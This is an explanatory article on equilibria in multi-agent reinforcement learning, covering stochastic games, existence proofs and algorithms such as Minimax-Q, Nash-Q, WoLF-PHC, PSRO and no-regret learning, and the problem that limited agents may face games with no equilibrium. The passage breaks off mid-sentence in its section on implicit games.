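# Multi-agent learning algorithms that rely on equilibria, and what happens when no equilibrium exists

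## Stochastic games, best responses and Nash equilibrium

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this in one environment, and each agent's rewards depend on what the others do. In robot soccer, for instance, a pass may earn a reward only if the goalkeeper moves to block the shot and no defender moves to intercept. No behaviour is best regardless of what the others do, so researchers need another way to define what the agents should learn. Most draw on game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, and in particular on the Nash equilibrium, a combination of behaviours in which no agent could do better by changing its own while the others keep theirs.

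Equilibria have been proved to exist in wide classes of games, but the proofs assume that agents can play any strategy. A learning agent in a large problem can play only the strategies that its neural network can represent, or that its memory and simplified model of the world allow. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (Bowling and Veloso, 2011; first appeared in 2004) showed that such limits can leave a game with no equilibrium. This result matters beyond the paper's examples because most multi-agent learning algorithms either compute an equilibrium or can converge only to one.

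### The game

The usual model is the stochastic game, or Markov game, which goes back to Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953). It has $n$ agents, a set of states $S$, and a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$. At every step the agents see the current state $s$ and choose their actions simultaneously. The state and their joint action $a$ determine each agent's reward $R_i(s,a)$ and the probability $T(s,a,s')$ that the next state is $s'$.

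A stochastic game with one agent is a Markov decision process, the setting of ordinary reinforcement learning. A stochastic game with one state is a matrix game, such as rock-paper-scissors, where the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both players 0. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum because the players' rewards always add up to zero; in a general-sum game they need not. Now suppose that a player who wins with rock also wins any draw in the next round. The game then has three states (no advantage, or an advantage to one player or the other), and playing rock can bring an advantage in the next round as well as an immediate reward.

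### Policies and values

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which game theorists call a strategy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) matches the two vocabularies term by term. A stationary policy gives the probability of each action in each state and does not change over time. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state. More complex policies can depend on the whole history of play.

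An agent often needs to randomise against opponents, though rarely when it acts alone in a fixed environment. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock loses to paper every time, but no opponent can gain on average against a player who throws each of the three with probability one third.

The value of a joint policy $\pi$ to agent $i$ is its long-run reward when everyone follows $\pi$. There are two common ways to add up that reward. Under discounted reward,

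$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = E_s\left[r_i^0 + \gamma\, r_i^1 + \gamma^2\, r_i^2 + \cdots\right],$$

where $E_s$ is the average over all the ways that play can go from state $s$, $r_i^t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. Under average reward every step counts equally, and the value is the limit of the mean reward per step as play goes on, so anything that happens in the first thousand rounds alone makes no difference.

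Bowling and Veloso define each agent's goal as maximising its value from one given starting state. The usual textbook goal is stronger, requiring a single policy that is best from every state. With discounting, an agent that can use any policy can achieve this, but an agent restricted to certain policies may have to give up reward in one state to gain it in another.

### Best response and equilibrium

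A best response for agent $i$ is any policy that earns it the most when the policies of all the other agents are fixed. If one player in rock-paper-scissors throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, then paper earns 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 a round against that player, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 1/4, so the only best response is to always throw paper. Against a player who throws each with probability one third, all three earn 0, so every policy is a best response.

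A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent plays a best response to the others. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each move with probability 1/3. Other games have several. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people would rather attend a concert together than apart, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each gets 2 if they attend that person's favourite together, 1 if they attend the other concert together, and 0 if they go separately. Both choosing Bach is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Stravinsky. In a third equilibrium, each chooses their favourite with probability 2/3, and they end up at different concerts so often that each earns only 2/3 on average.

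Learning algorithms seldom land on an equilibrium exactly. An approximate equilibrium, or $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, is a joint policy from which no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching alone. Exploitability adds the possible gains up over all agents:

$$\sum_i \left( \max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{\langle \pi_i', \pi_{-i} \rangle} - V_i^{\pi} \right),$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except $i$. It is zero exactly at an equilibrium. If both players always throw rock, each could gain 1 by changing to paper, and the exploitability is 2. If one plays one third each and the other favours rock as above, only the first player can gain, and the exploitability is 1/4.

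Two weaker notions of equilibrium allow the agents to coordinate. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each agent only its own action. No agent gains by choosing a different action from the one it was told. In Bach or Stravinsky, the mediator can toss a coin to choose a concert and send both people to it, which gives each of them an average payoff of 1.5.

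In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each agent decides whether to follow its recommended strategy before seeing it, and no agent gains by opting out. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but neither converse holds.

### Randomising at every step or once at the start

An agent can randomise by drawing a fresh action each time it has to act, which is a stochastic policy, or by drawing one whole policy at the start and following it throughout, which is a mixture of policies. Bowling and Veloso work with stochastic policies, partly because they are much more compact. For an agent with 3 actions in each of 10 states, writing down a stationary stochastic policy takes 30 numbers, while writing down a distribution over all the deterministic policies takes 59,049.

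Randomising once before play can have very different results from randomising every round. For example, a player might pick rock, paper or scissors at random before the first round and then repeat that choice forever. In round one, an opponent can't distinguish this player from one who randomises every round. From round two on, an opponent who has been watching can win every time.

The distinction disappears, though, for an agent with perfect recall, meaning one that forgets nothing it has seen or done. Such an agent can imitate any mixture with a stochastic policy. At each step, it works out from its history how likely it is to be following each policy in the mixture, then draws its next action from the policies' action probabilities, averaged using those likelihoods as weights. In the example, it randomises in round one and repeats itself afterwards. Conversely, it can imitate any stochastic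 policy with a mixture by drawing an action for every possible history before play begins, which gives a deterministic plan chosen at random. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) states for stochastic games in general that both forms of randomising produce the same distribution over courses of play.

If the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent can match the mixture's expected reward without full memory, because that reward depends only on how often each action is taken in each state. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) shows how to do this for problems of finite length. In each state and at each time step, the agent chooses each action with probability equal to that action's share of the mixture's visits to that state at that step. The resulting policy needs only the current state and time step.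 However, the agent must be able to set its action probabilities separately in each state, which an agent with a small network may be unable to do.

### Why equilibria exist

John Nash proved that every matrix game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that the agents may randomise. His proof in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) is only a few paragraphs long because it relies mainly on a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941.

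Kakutani's theorem applies to a rule that assigns to each point of a region a set of points in the same region. Under the following conditions, some point belongs to its own assigned set. The region must be closed, bounded and convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points). Each assigned set must be non-empty and convex. Finally, if a sequence of points approaches a limit, and points chosen from their assigned sets also approach a limit, the second limit must belong to the set assigned to the first.

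Nash took the region to be the set of all joint policies and assigned to each joint policy the set of best responses to it. A joint policy that belongs to its own set is an equilibrium, because every agent already plays a best response. The conditions are easy to check in a matrix game. Expected reward varies continuously with the probabilities, so best responses exist and the rule has no gaps. The best-response sets are convex because an agent's expected reward is a weighted average of the expected rewards of its individual actions, so any mixture of two policies that achieve the maximum also achieves it.

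A fixed point may not exist if the best-response sets are not convex. Suppose the region is the numbers from 0 to 1, and the rule assigns 1 to every number below one half and 0 to every number above it. The no-gaps condition then requires the set at one half to contain both 0 and 1. If it contains nothing else, no number belongs to its own set, so there is no fixed point. If the set is convex, it also contains every number in between, including one half, which is therefore a fixed point.

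Shapley studied two-agent zero-sum games with many states in which, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* describes them, play has some chance of ending at every step. Discounting has the same effect on expected total reward as continuing with probability $\gamma$. Shapley proved that such a game has a value, an amount that one agent can guarantee itself and the other can stop it from exceeding, and that both agents have stationary policies that achieve this. The proof uses repeated approximation rather than Kakutani's theorem. It starts with any guess at each state's value, adds the discounted guesses to the immediate rewards, solves the resulting matrix game in each state, and uses the values of those games as the new guesses. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to a single answer.

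*Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (Fink, 1964) extended the result to discounted games with any number of agents and any rewards, and Masayuki Takahashi did so independently in the same year. According to *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces* (Saldi, Arslan and Yüksel, 2024), Fink applied a theorem related to Kakutani's to best responses among stationary policies. Convexity no longer follows from simple averaging here, because a stationary policy is used repeatedly and its value is therefore not a weighted average over its action probabilities. For example, an action with probability $p$ is chosen twice in a row with probability $p^2$.

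The argument still holds because agent $i$ faces a Markov decision process once the other agents' policies are fixed. Each action in each state then has a well-defined long-run value, and Guo and Laurière give the standard result that any policy which puts probability only on the highest-value actions is optimal. A state-by-state mixture of two such policies also uses only those actions. The set of best responses is therefore convex, as long as "best" means best from every state and the agent can choose its probabilities in each state independently.

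Fink's theorem covers games with finitely many states and actions. With a continuum of states, stationary equilibria can fail to exist even under discounting. Saldi and colleagues obtain approximate stationary equilibria under fairly mild continuity conditions by dividing the states into a fine, finite grid and solving the game on it.

### Average reward, and what is still open

The fixed-point method does not work in general under average reward, because a tiny change in a policy can change its value by a large amount. The standard example is the Big Match, which Dean Gillette introduced in 1957. Each day one player picks 0 or 1 and the other tries to predict the pick, scoring 1 for a correct prediction. This continues until the predictor first says 1, after which that day's score repeats forever.

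A predictor who never says 1 averages a full point a day if the picker always picks 0, but gets nothing if the picker always picks 1. A predictor who says 1 with any fixed positive probability eventually gets stuck at 0 if the picker always picks 0. So a stationary predictor cannot guarantee itself more than 0. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed in 1968 that a predictor who adjusts the chance of saying 1 to the picker's past picks can guarantee an average as close to 1/2 as it likes, but never quite 1/2.

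Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that every finite zero-sum game with two agents has a value under average reward. Bowling and Veloso list this among the theorems on the existence of equilibria, but it guarantees only that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, there are policies that come within $\varepsilon$ of the value. These policies may depend on the entire history. The Big Match, for example, has no exact equilibrium.

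Bowling and Veloso avoid this problem by assuming that average-reward games are ergodic, meaning that every state can be reached from every other whatever the agents do. Matthew Sobel proved in 1971 that such games have stationary equilibria for any number of agents and with general-sum rewards.

They described the general-sum case without that assumption as an open problem. Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite game with two agents has approximate equilibria in which one joint policy works for all sufficiently long horizons. In July 2026, Neyman still listed the question as unresolved for three or more agents. Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, call it one of the main open problems in game theory and settle one more special class. If a mediator may send the agents private signals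 as play proceeds, such equilibria exist in every finite game, as Solan and Vieille showed in 2002.

These existence proofs rely on the agents having every relevant policy available. Nash's argument uses every mixture of actions, and Fink's uses the freedom to choose actions in one state independently of the others. Under average reward, the policies may need unlimited memory. The constructions for several agents commonly rely on a threat to punish any agent that deviates, and an agent that cannot remember the deviation cannot carry out the threat. Agents with limited policies can at most reach a restricted equilibrium, in which no agent gains by switching to another policy it can play. When policies are missing, the best-response sets may also no longer be convex.

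## How learning algorithms depend on an equilibrium

Bowling and Veloso sort multi-agent learning algorithms into two groups. Equilibrium learners compute an equilibrium as part of each update, so they explicitly depend on one existing. Best-response learners only try to do well against whatever the other agents are doing, but they depend on an equilibrium implicitly, because when several of them learn together, they can all stop changing their policies only at an equilibrium. Two other families fit this division less neatly, since policy-space response oracles mix the two approaches and no-regret learning has a guarantee that holds even when no Nash equilibrium exists.

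### Minimax-Q

The oldest equilibrium learner extends Q-learning, a standard algorithm for a single agent that does not know how its environment works. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action, which stands for the discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. When the agent takes $a$ in $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $s'$, it moves the entry part of the way towards what it has just seen:

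$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. The maximum estimates the value of the next state, assuming the agent takes its best action there.

Against an opponent, an agent has no best action until it knows what the opponent will do. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), therefore replaced the maximum with the value of a zero-sum matrix game. His algorithm, Minimax-Q, indexes the table by the opponent's action $o$ as well, and repeats these steps:

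1. In state $s$, draw an action $a$ from the current policy $\pi(s,\cdot)$, or occasionally pick one uniformly at random so that every action keeps getting tried. Littman explored in this way 20% of the time.
2. Observe the opponent's action $o$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and set $Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o) + \alpha\,(r + \gamma V(s'))$.
3. Treat the entries for state $s$ as the payoffs of a matrix game and find the action probabilities with the best worst case:
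$$V(s) = \max_{\pi(s,\cdot)} \min_{o} \sum_a \pi(s,a)\,Q(s,a,o).$$
Store the maximising probabilities as the new $\pi(s,\cdot)$.
4. Lower $\alpha$ slightly and continue.

Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, solves step 3. Suppose each player has two actions in some state, and the table holds 1 when the two actions match and 0 when they differ. The agent's best policy is to choose each action half the time, and the state is worth 0.5. If an update lowers one of the 1s to 0.68, the agent should choose the action for that entry with probability 0.6, and the state's value falls to about 0.40. The agent chooses this action more often even though its reward has fallen, because otherwise the opponent could hold the agent's expected reward below 0.40.

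When both players can use any action probabilities, the policy from step 3 is also one side of a Nash equilibrium of that matrix game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the highest expected payoff the agent can guarantee itself equals the lowest the opponent can hold it to, a result known as the minimax theorem. Littman and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 1996 that Minimax-Q converges to the equilibrium of the whole game if both players keep exploring, no matter how the opponent otherwise behaves.

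Littman tested Minimax-Q on a simple soccer game played on a four-by-five grid. He trained two policies with Minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, for a million steps each. One of the Q-learning policies, trained against another Q-learner, won 76% of its games against a hand-written opponent, more than either Minimax-Q policy. He then froze each policy and trained a new Q-learner to beat it. The Minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5% of these games, short of the 50% that a true equilibrium policy would win. The Q-learning policies won none, because Q-learning produces deterministic policies and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

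When agents cannot use every policy, there may be no equilibrium, but there may still be a policy with the best worst case. In rock-paper-scissors with only deterministic policies, each of the three choices can lose, so the most the agent can guarantee itself is −1. If the opponent has to commit to a move first, the agent can get 1. The difference between these two amounts, called the duality gap, is 2. All three choices are optimal in the worst case, but none is part of an equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso call equilibrium learners mostly ill-defined without equilibria, but they make an exception for Minimax-Q because a worst-case optimal policy can still exist.

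The exception is limited because step 3 sets the probabilities in each state separately. An agent that must act identically in several states may be unable to play the resulting policy, and then has to find its best worst-case policy by optimising over all states at once.

### Nash-Q, Friend-or-Foe-Q and Correlated-Q

Minimax-Q applies only to two agents with opposed rewards. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended the idea to general-sum games. In Nash-Q each agent keeps a table for every agent, itself included, which means that it has to observe everybody's rewards. For each agent $j$ it makes the update

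$$Q_j(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_j(s,a) + \alpha\left(r_j + \gamma\,\mathrm{Nash}_j(s')\right),$$

where $a$ is now the joint action. The tables for state $s'$ define a matrix game, called the stage game, and $\mathrm{Nash}_j(s')$ is agent $j$'s expected payoff in a Nash equilibrium of it.

Nash's theorem guarantees that every stage game has an equilibrium if the agents can choose any action probabilities. If they can play only deterministic actions and the stage game resembles rock-paper-scissors, $\mathrm{Nash}_j(s')$ has no value and the update is undefined. The effect is less visible when a restriction links the agents' choices across several states, because each stage game still has an equilibrium and the update can still be computed. However, the agents may be unable to play the policy that the algorithm assembles from these equilibria.

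Even when agents are unrestricted and an equilibrium exists, learning can fail because a stage game can have several equilibria. In Bach or Stravinsky, for example, the Bach-lover's program may compute the equilibrium at the Bach concert while the other program computes the one at the Stravinsky concert. Each program records a value of 2 for its owner, but if each acts on its own calculation, the players attend different concerts and both get 0. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives this kind of mismatch as a cause of divergence.

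The convergence proof for Nash-Q avoids the problem by making strong assumptions. The proof requires that either every stage game that arises during learning has a joint action that gives all agents their highest payoff, or every one has a saddle point, an equilibrium at which no agent loses if the others deviate. All agents must also use that equilibrium in their updates. Hu and Wellman tested the algorithm on two small grid games whose stage games violated these assumptions. It always converged in the game with one set of equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three sets.

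*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) replaces those assumptions with a fixed rule for choosing among equilibria in games of finite length. In the experiments, the rule ranks the equilibria of each stage game by the sum of all agents' expected payoffs. The proof also requires the values of the chosen equilibria to converge as the payoff estimates converge. Otherwise, a small error in the estimates could make the rule switch to an equilibrium with very different values.

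*Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) introduces Friend-or-Foe-Q, which does not need to compute a general-sum equilibrium. The designer tells the agent in advance whether each other agent is a friend or a foe. Against a foe, the agent values the next state by its worst case, as in Minimax-Q. With a friend, it uses the highest entry in its own table, assuming that the friend will help it get there. Both values always exist, so the update is always defined and the Q-values converge. For the Q-values to describe an equilibrium with friends, the game needs an equilibrium that gives everyone their highest possible payoff. With foes, it needs one at which nobody loses if the others deviate. Without such an equilibrium, the values can be badly wrong. In Bach or Stravinsky, two agents that treat each other as friends each expect 2, go to their own favourite concert and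 get 0.

*Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich, 2005) presents Correlated-Q, which uses a correlated equilibrium of the stage game instead of a Nash equilibrium. Linear programming finds a correlated equilibrium quickly. Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in a matrix game (*Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games*, 2026), so no known algorithm is fast on every instance, and most theorists doubt that one exists. Every finite matrix game has a correlated equilibrium, since every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. However, the agents need a shared signal to play one, and they have to agree on which one to use. Greenwald and colleagues learned correlated equilibrium policies on a standard set of test games, but they proved convergence only for some variants of the algorithm, and only in zero-sum games and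 games where all agents have the same reward.

Newer algorithms build on these methods. Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes Nash-DQN, which replaces the table with a deep neural network and solves a matrix game at each update. *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) also combines Minimax-Q with a neural network. For games small enough for a table, related algorithms find an approximate equilibrium in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

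### Best-response learners

Equilibrium learners need a lot of information and often some coordination, while best-response learners require less of the agents. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) argues that many equilibrium learners are better seen as ways of computing an equilibrium than as rules that self-interested agents would adopt.

The simplest multi-agent learning algorithm is independent Q-learning, in which each agent runs ordinary Q-learning and treats the others as part of its environment. Q-learning's convergence proof requires the environment's rules to stay fixed, but here they change as the other agents learn.

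In fictitious play, an agent counts how often its opponent has chosen each action and plays a best response to those frequencies. Policy gradient methods represent a policy as a set of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, and repeatedly adjust them in the direction that most increases the agent's expected reward. In self-play, every agent learns in this way against the others or against copies of itself.

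WoLF-PHC also makes small changes to the policy, but at a variable speed. Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, named its principle "Win or Learn Fast". PHC stands for policy hill-climbing. The agent learns Q-values for its own actions by ordinary Q-learning and keeps both its current policy $\pi$ and a running average $\bar\pi$ of its past policies. At each step it shifts some probability towards the action with the highest Q-value. It counts itself as winning in state $s$ if

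$$\sum_a \pi(s,a)\,Q(s,a) > \sum_a \bar\pi(s,a)\,Q(s,a),$$

that is, if its current policy does better than its average policy would against the opponent it now faces. When it is winning it shifts a small amount of probability, and otherwise a larger amount.

Suppose an agent in rock-paper-scissors currently plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, while its average policy plays each move a third of the time. Its opponent plays paper half the time and the other two moves a quarter each. Rock then earns −1/4 a round, paper 0 and scissors 1/4. The current policy earns −1/16 and the average policy earns 0, so the agent is losing and moves quickly towards scissors. If it had already favoured scissors, it would have been winning and would have moved slowly, giving the opponent time to adapt before the agent overshot. Bowling and Veloso proved that the principle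 leads to convergence in self-play for a restricted class of repeated matrix games. For other games, their evidence was experimental.

### Why they can stop only at an equilibrium

All of these algorithms can run without an equilibrium. Their connection to equilibria comes from an argument about what happens if learning converges.

1. Suppose that every agent's policy converges, so that the joint policy approaches some limit $\pi^*$.
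2. Suppose also that each learner is rational in Bowling and Veloso's sense: whenever the other agents' policies converge, its own policy converges to a best response to them.
3. Take any agent $i$. By the first assumption the others' policies converge to $\pi^*_{-i}$, so by the second assumption agent $i$'s policy converges to a best response to $\pi^*_{-i}$. Its limit is $\pi^*_i$, so $\pi^*_i$ is a best response to $\pi^*_{-i}$.
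4. This holds for every agent, so $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium.

For limited agents, "best response" in the second assumption has to mean the best policy that the agent can play, so $\pi^*$ is a restricted equilibrium. If the game has no restricted equilibrium, rational learners cannot all converge. For example, independent Q-learners end up with deterministic policies, and rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in deterministic policies, so two Q-learners that respond optimally to each other can never both converge in that game.

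The argument does not guarantee that learning converges when an equilibrium does exist. In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed that convergence cannot be guaranteed for broad classes of games if the learning rule is uncoupled, meaning that no agent's updates use the other agents' rewards. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) emphasizes the contrast between this result and Nash's existence theorem.

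Convergence proofs cover particular kinds of game and often depend on details of the algorithm. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) proves that two agents using policy gradient in a zero-sum stochastic game reach an equilibrium if one learns much more slowly than the other. According to *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, convergence is poorly understood outside two-player zero-sum games and potential games, in which a single function tracks every agent's gain from changing its policy.

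Learning algorithms can also fail to satisfy the assumption of rationality. A policy gradient method with a neural network improves the policy until no small change helps, even though a large change might still help a great deal. Littman described a related problem in 1994, warning that two Q-learners trained together can "lock up", each stopping early at a policy that is only locally best. A learning rate that shrinks too fast can also freeze a policy at any point. So if all agents stop changing in a game that has no restricted equilibrium, at least one of them has failed to find its best response. Stable training curves alone are not evidence that the agents have reached an equilibrium.

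Agents using fictitious play may keep changing their actions even as the frequency of each action converges. In rock-paper-scissors, two such agents switch moves forever, while the share of rounds in which an agent plays any given move approaches one third. These frequencies are an equilibrium only if the agents can randomise.

### Policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, combine an equilibrium calculation with best-response learning. Lanctot and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the method for games too large to solve directly. It treats whole policies as if they were single moves in a matrix game. In its usual form it works as follows:

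1. Start with a small population of policies for each agent, perhaps just one that acts at random.
2. Play the policies against one another and record the average payoffs in a matrix. This defines a small game, the restricted game, in which a move means choosing a policy from the population.
3. Solve the restricted game, usually for a Nash equilibrium. The solution, called the meta-strategy, is a probability distribution over the population.
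4. For each agent, train a new policy to be a best response to the others' meta-strategies, usually with deep reinforcement learning. The training procedure is called the oracle.
5. Add the new policies to the population and go back to step 2. Stop when the new policies no longer improve on the meta-strategy.

In rock-paper-scissors, the loop adds two policies before it stops. If both players start with only rock, the best response is paper. In the game with rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. With all three in the population, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time, and the loop stops because no response does better. If the algorithm put all the weight on the newest policy instead of solving the restricted game, it would be iterated best response, which Lanctot and colleagues count as a special case of PSRO. Here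 it would cycle endlessly from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

Step 3 of the loop computes an equilibrium of the restricted game. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) points out that this is a standard equilibrium problem even if the full set of strategies is infinite, because the population is finite at every stage. Nash's theorem therefore guarantees that an equilibrium exists, however limited the individual policies are. This guarantee depends on the meta-strategy being a mixture of policies, which the agent's network may be unable to imitate with a single stochastic policy.

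Some versions do not use an equilibrium in step 3. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) lists equal weights for all policies as a common alternative and uses language models to search for better rules.

An equilibrium of the restricted game need not be close to one of the full game. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that for any rule that chooses the meta-strategy using only payoffs within the current population, and any number $N$, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with $N$ strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches it only after adding every strategy. With the Nash equilibrium as the rule and an exact oracle, PSRO does reach an equilibrium in finitely many steps in two-player zero-sum games.

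Their remedy, Global PSRO, evaluates a population by its population exploitability, the lowest exploitability of any mixture of its policies. In the game with only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to always play paper, which loses 1 a round to scissors. Playing rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3 loses at most 1/3 a round to any opponent, so the population can do better than its own equilibrium. Global PSRO trains responses to several different mixtures, estimates the population exploitability that would result from adding each, and keeps the response that lowers it most. On several benchmark games, it came closer to equilibrium than earlier versions of PSRO with the same amount of play.

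The guarantee of finite convergence relies on an oracle that always finds a best response. A deep reinforcement learning oracle finds only approximate best responses, and only among the policies its network can represent. If it fails to improve on the meta-strategy, the agents are at an equilibrium relative to the policies it can find. Exact checks are rarely possible. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) says that only small discrete games allow an exhaustive search for best responses.

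The equilibrium claim that a PSRO result supports therefore depends on the choice of oracle. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), the oracle is a language model that writes each new policy as a human-readable program, so the result holds relative to the programs the model can write.

### No-regret learning

Regret compares an agent's past rewards with what it could have earned by playing one action throughout. In a matrix game repeated for $T$ rounds, agent $i$'s regret is

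$$\max_{a \in A_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( R_i(a, a_{-i}^t) - R_i(a^t) \right),$$

where $a^t$ is the joint action in round $t$ and $a_{-i}^t$ is the others' part of it. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round tends to zero whatever the other agents do.

If all agents use such algorithms, the frequencies of their joint actions over the $T$ rounds form a probability distribution. Agent $i$'s average regret is what it would gain by opting out of that distribution and always playing its best single action. If no agent's average regret exceeds $\varepsilon$, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by opting out, so the distribution is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. This argument does not require the agents' policies to converge or a Nash equilibrium to exist.

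*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) summarises the standard results. If regret grows like $T^{\alpha}$, where the exponent $\alpha$ is below 1, the error shrinks like $T^{\alpha-1}$. For example, if regret grows like the square root of $T$, the error after 10,000 rounds is on the order of one hundredth. In two-player zero-sum games, the average payoffs also approach the Nash value. Swap regret, a stricter measure, is how much an agent could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. If all agents keep their swap regret low, the record of play approaches a correlated equilibrium.

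The agents must randomise for this to work. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent that can predict a deterministic player wins every round, so the player's total payoff after $T$ rounds is $-T$. Against the same opponent moves, the total payoffs from always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors sum to 0. The best of the three is therefore at least 0, and the player's regret is at least $T$. An agent with a finite set of playable policies can use a no-regret algorithm by treating each policy as one action and drawing a policy at random in each round. The no-regret guarantee then holds only relative to the policies in that set.

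In games with many states, an action's value in one state depends on how the agents will behave in later states, which changes as they learn. Yorulmaz and Basar (2025), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, address this with an algorithm that learns in stages and adjusts its learning rates during play. It reduces the error to order $\log T / T$, from an earlier best of $\log^5 T / T$.

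This more general guarantee is weaker. It applies to the joint record of play, in which the agents' actions may be correlated. Outside two-player zero-sum games, it does not give each agent an individual policy that is a best response to the others, and the agents' policies may keep changing for as long as they learn.

### What each algorithm needs

| Algorithm | What must exist | In which policy set | What the guarantee becomes otherwise |
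|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | An equilibrium of the zero-sum matrix game in each state | All action probabilities, chosen separately in each state | The best worst-case reward, from a policy that may be part of no equilibrium |
| Nash-Q | A Nash equilibrium of each stage game; for the convergence proof, a shared optimum or a saddle point | All action probabilities, chosen separately in each state | Update undefined if a stage game has no equilibrium; possible divergence if it has several |
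| Friend-or-Foe-Q | An equilibrium that is best for everyone (friends) or at which nobody loses if others deviate (foes) | All action probabilities, chosen separately in each state | Q-values still converge; for friends they may be unattainable, and for foes they are worst-case values |
| Correlated-Q | A correlated equilibrium of each stage game | Distributions over joint actions, with a shared signal | Update undefined if none exists; convergence proved only for zero-sum and common-interest games |
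| Independent Q-learning | An equilibrium in deterministic policies | Deterministic stationary policies | Agents that respond optimally cannot all converge |
| Fictitious play | A Nash equilibrium of the matrix game | All probability distributions over actions | Frequencies cannot settle; if agents cannot randomise, frequencies may settle while actions keep changing |
| WoLF-PHC | A restricted equilibrium | Stochastic policies that the agent can play | Agents that respond optimally cannot all converge |
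| Policy gradient in self-play | A restricted equilibrium | Policies that the network can represent | Policies keep changing, or stop where only small changes fail to help |
| PSRO | An equilibrium of the restricted game, which always exists, and one of the full game | Mixtures of whole policies, drawn once at the start | An equilibrium only relative to the policies that the oracle can find |
| No-regret learning | No Nash equilibrium | Random choices from a finite set of actions or policies | The record of play still approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium |

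## Policies an agent cannot play, and restricted equilibrium

Equilibrium learners try to compute an equilibrium, and best-response learners can converge only to one, so both have a problem if the agents' limitations mean that no equilibrium exists. Bowling and Veloso define a limitation as "anything that can restrict the agent from learning or playing optimal policies". They distinguish physical limitations, which come from the agent's body and surroundings, from rational ones, which a designer imposes to make learning tractable.

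Physical limitations include a broken motor, safety code that halts a robot near any obstacle, and a sensor that cannot tell two places apart. Rational limitations include extra rewards for intermediate steps, forced exploration, a ready-made solution to part of the task, and a policy with far fewer parameters than there are states. Some limitations amount to playing a different game, which has an equilibrium for the usual reasons, but others remove policies in a way that no ordinary game can express. Bowling and Veloso therefore use two formal models.

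### Implicit games

A limited agent may be playing optimally in a stochastic game other than the original one. Bowling and Veloso call this other game the implicit game. It has the same agents and states but may have its own actions $\hat A_i$, transition probabilities $\hat T$ and rewards $\hat R_i$. Each implicit action must correspond to something the agent could do in the original game. Formally, choosing $\hat a_i$ in state $s$ means taking each original action $a_i$ with some probability $\tau_i(s,\hat a_i,a_i)$, and the transitions must satisfy

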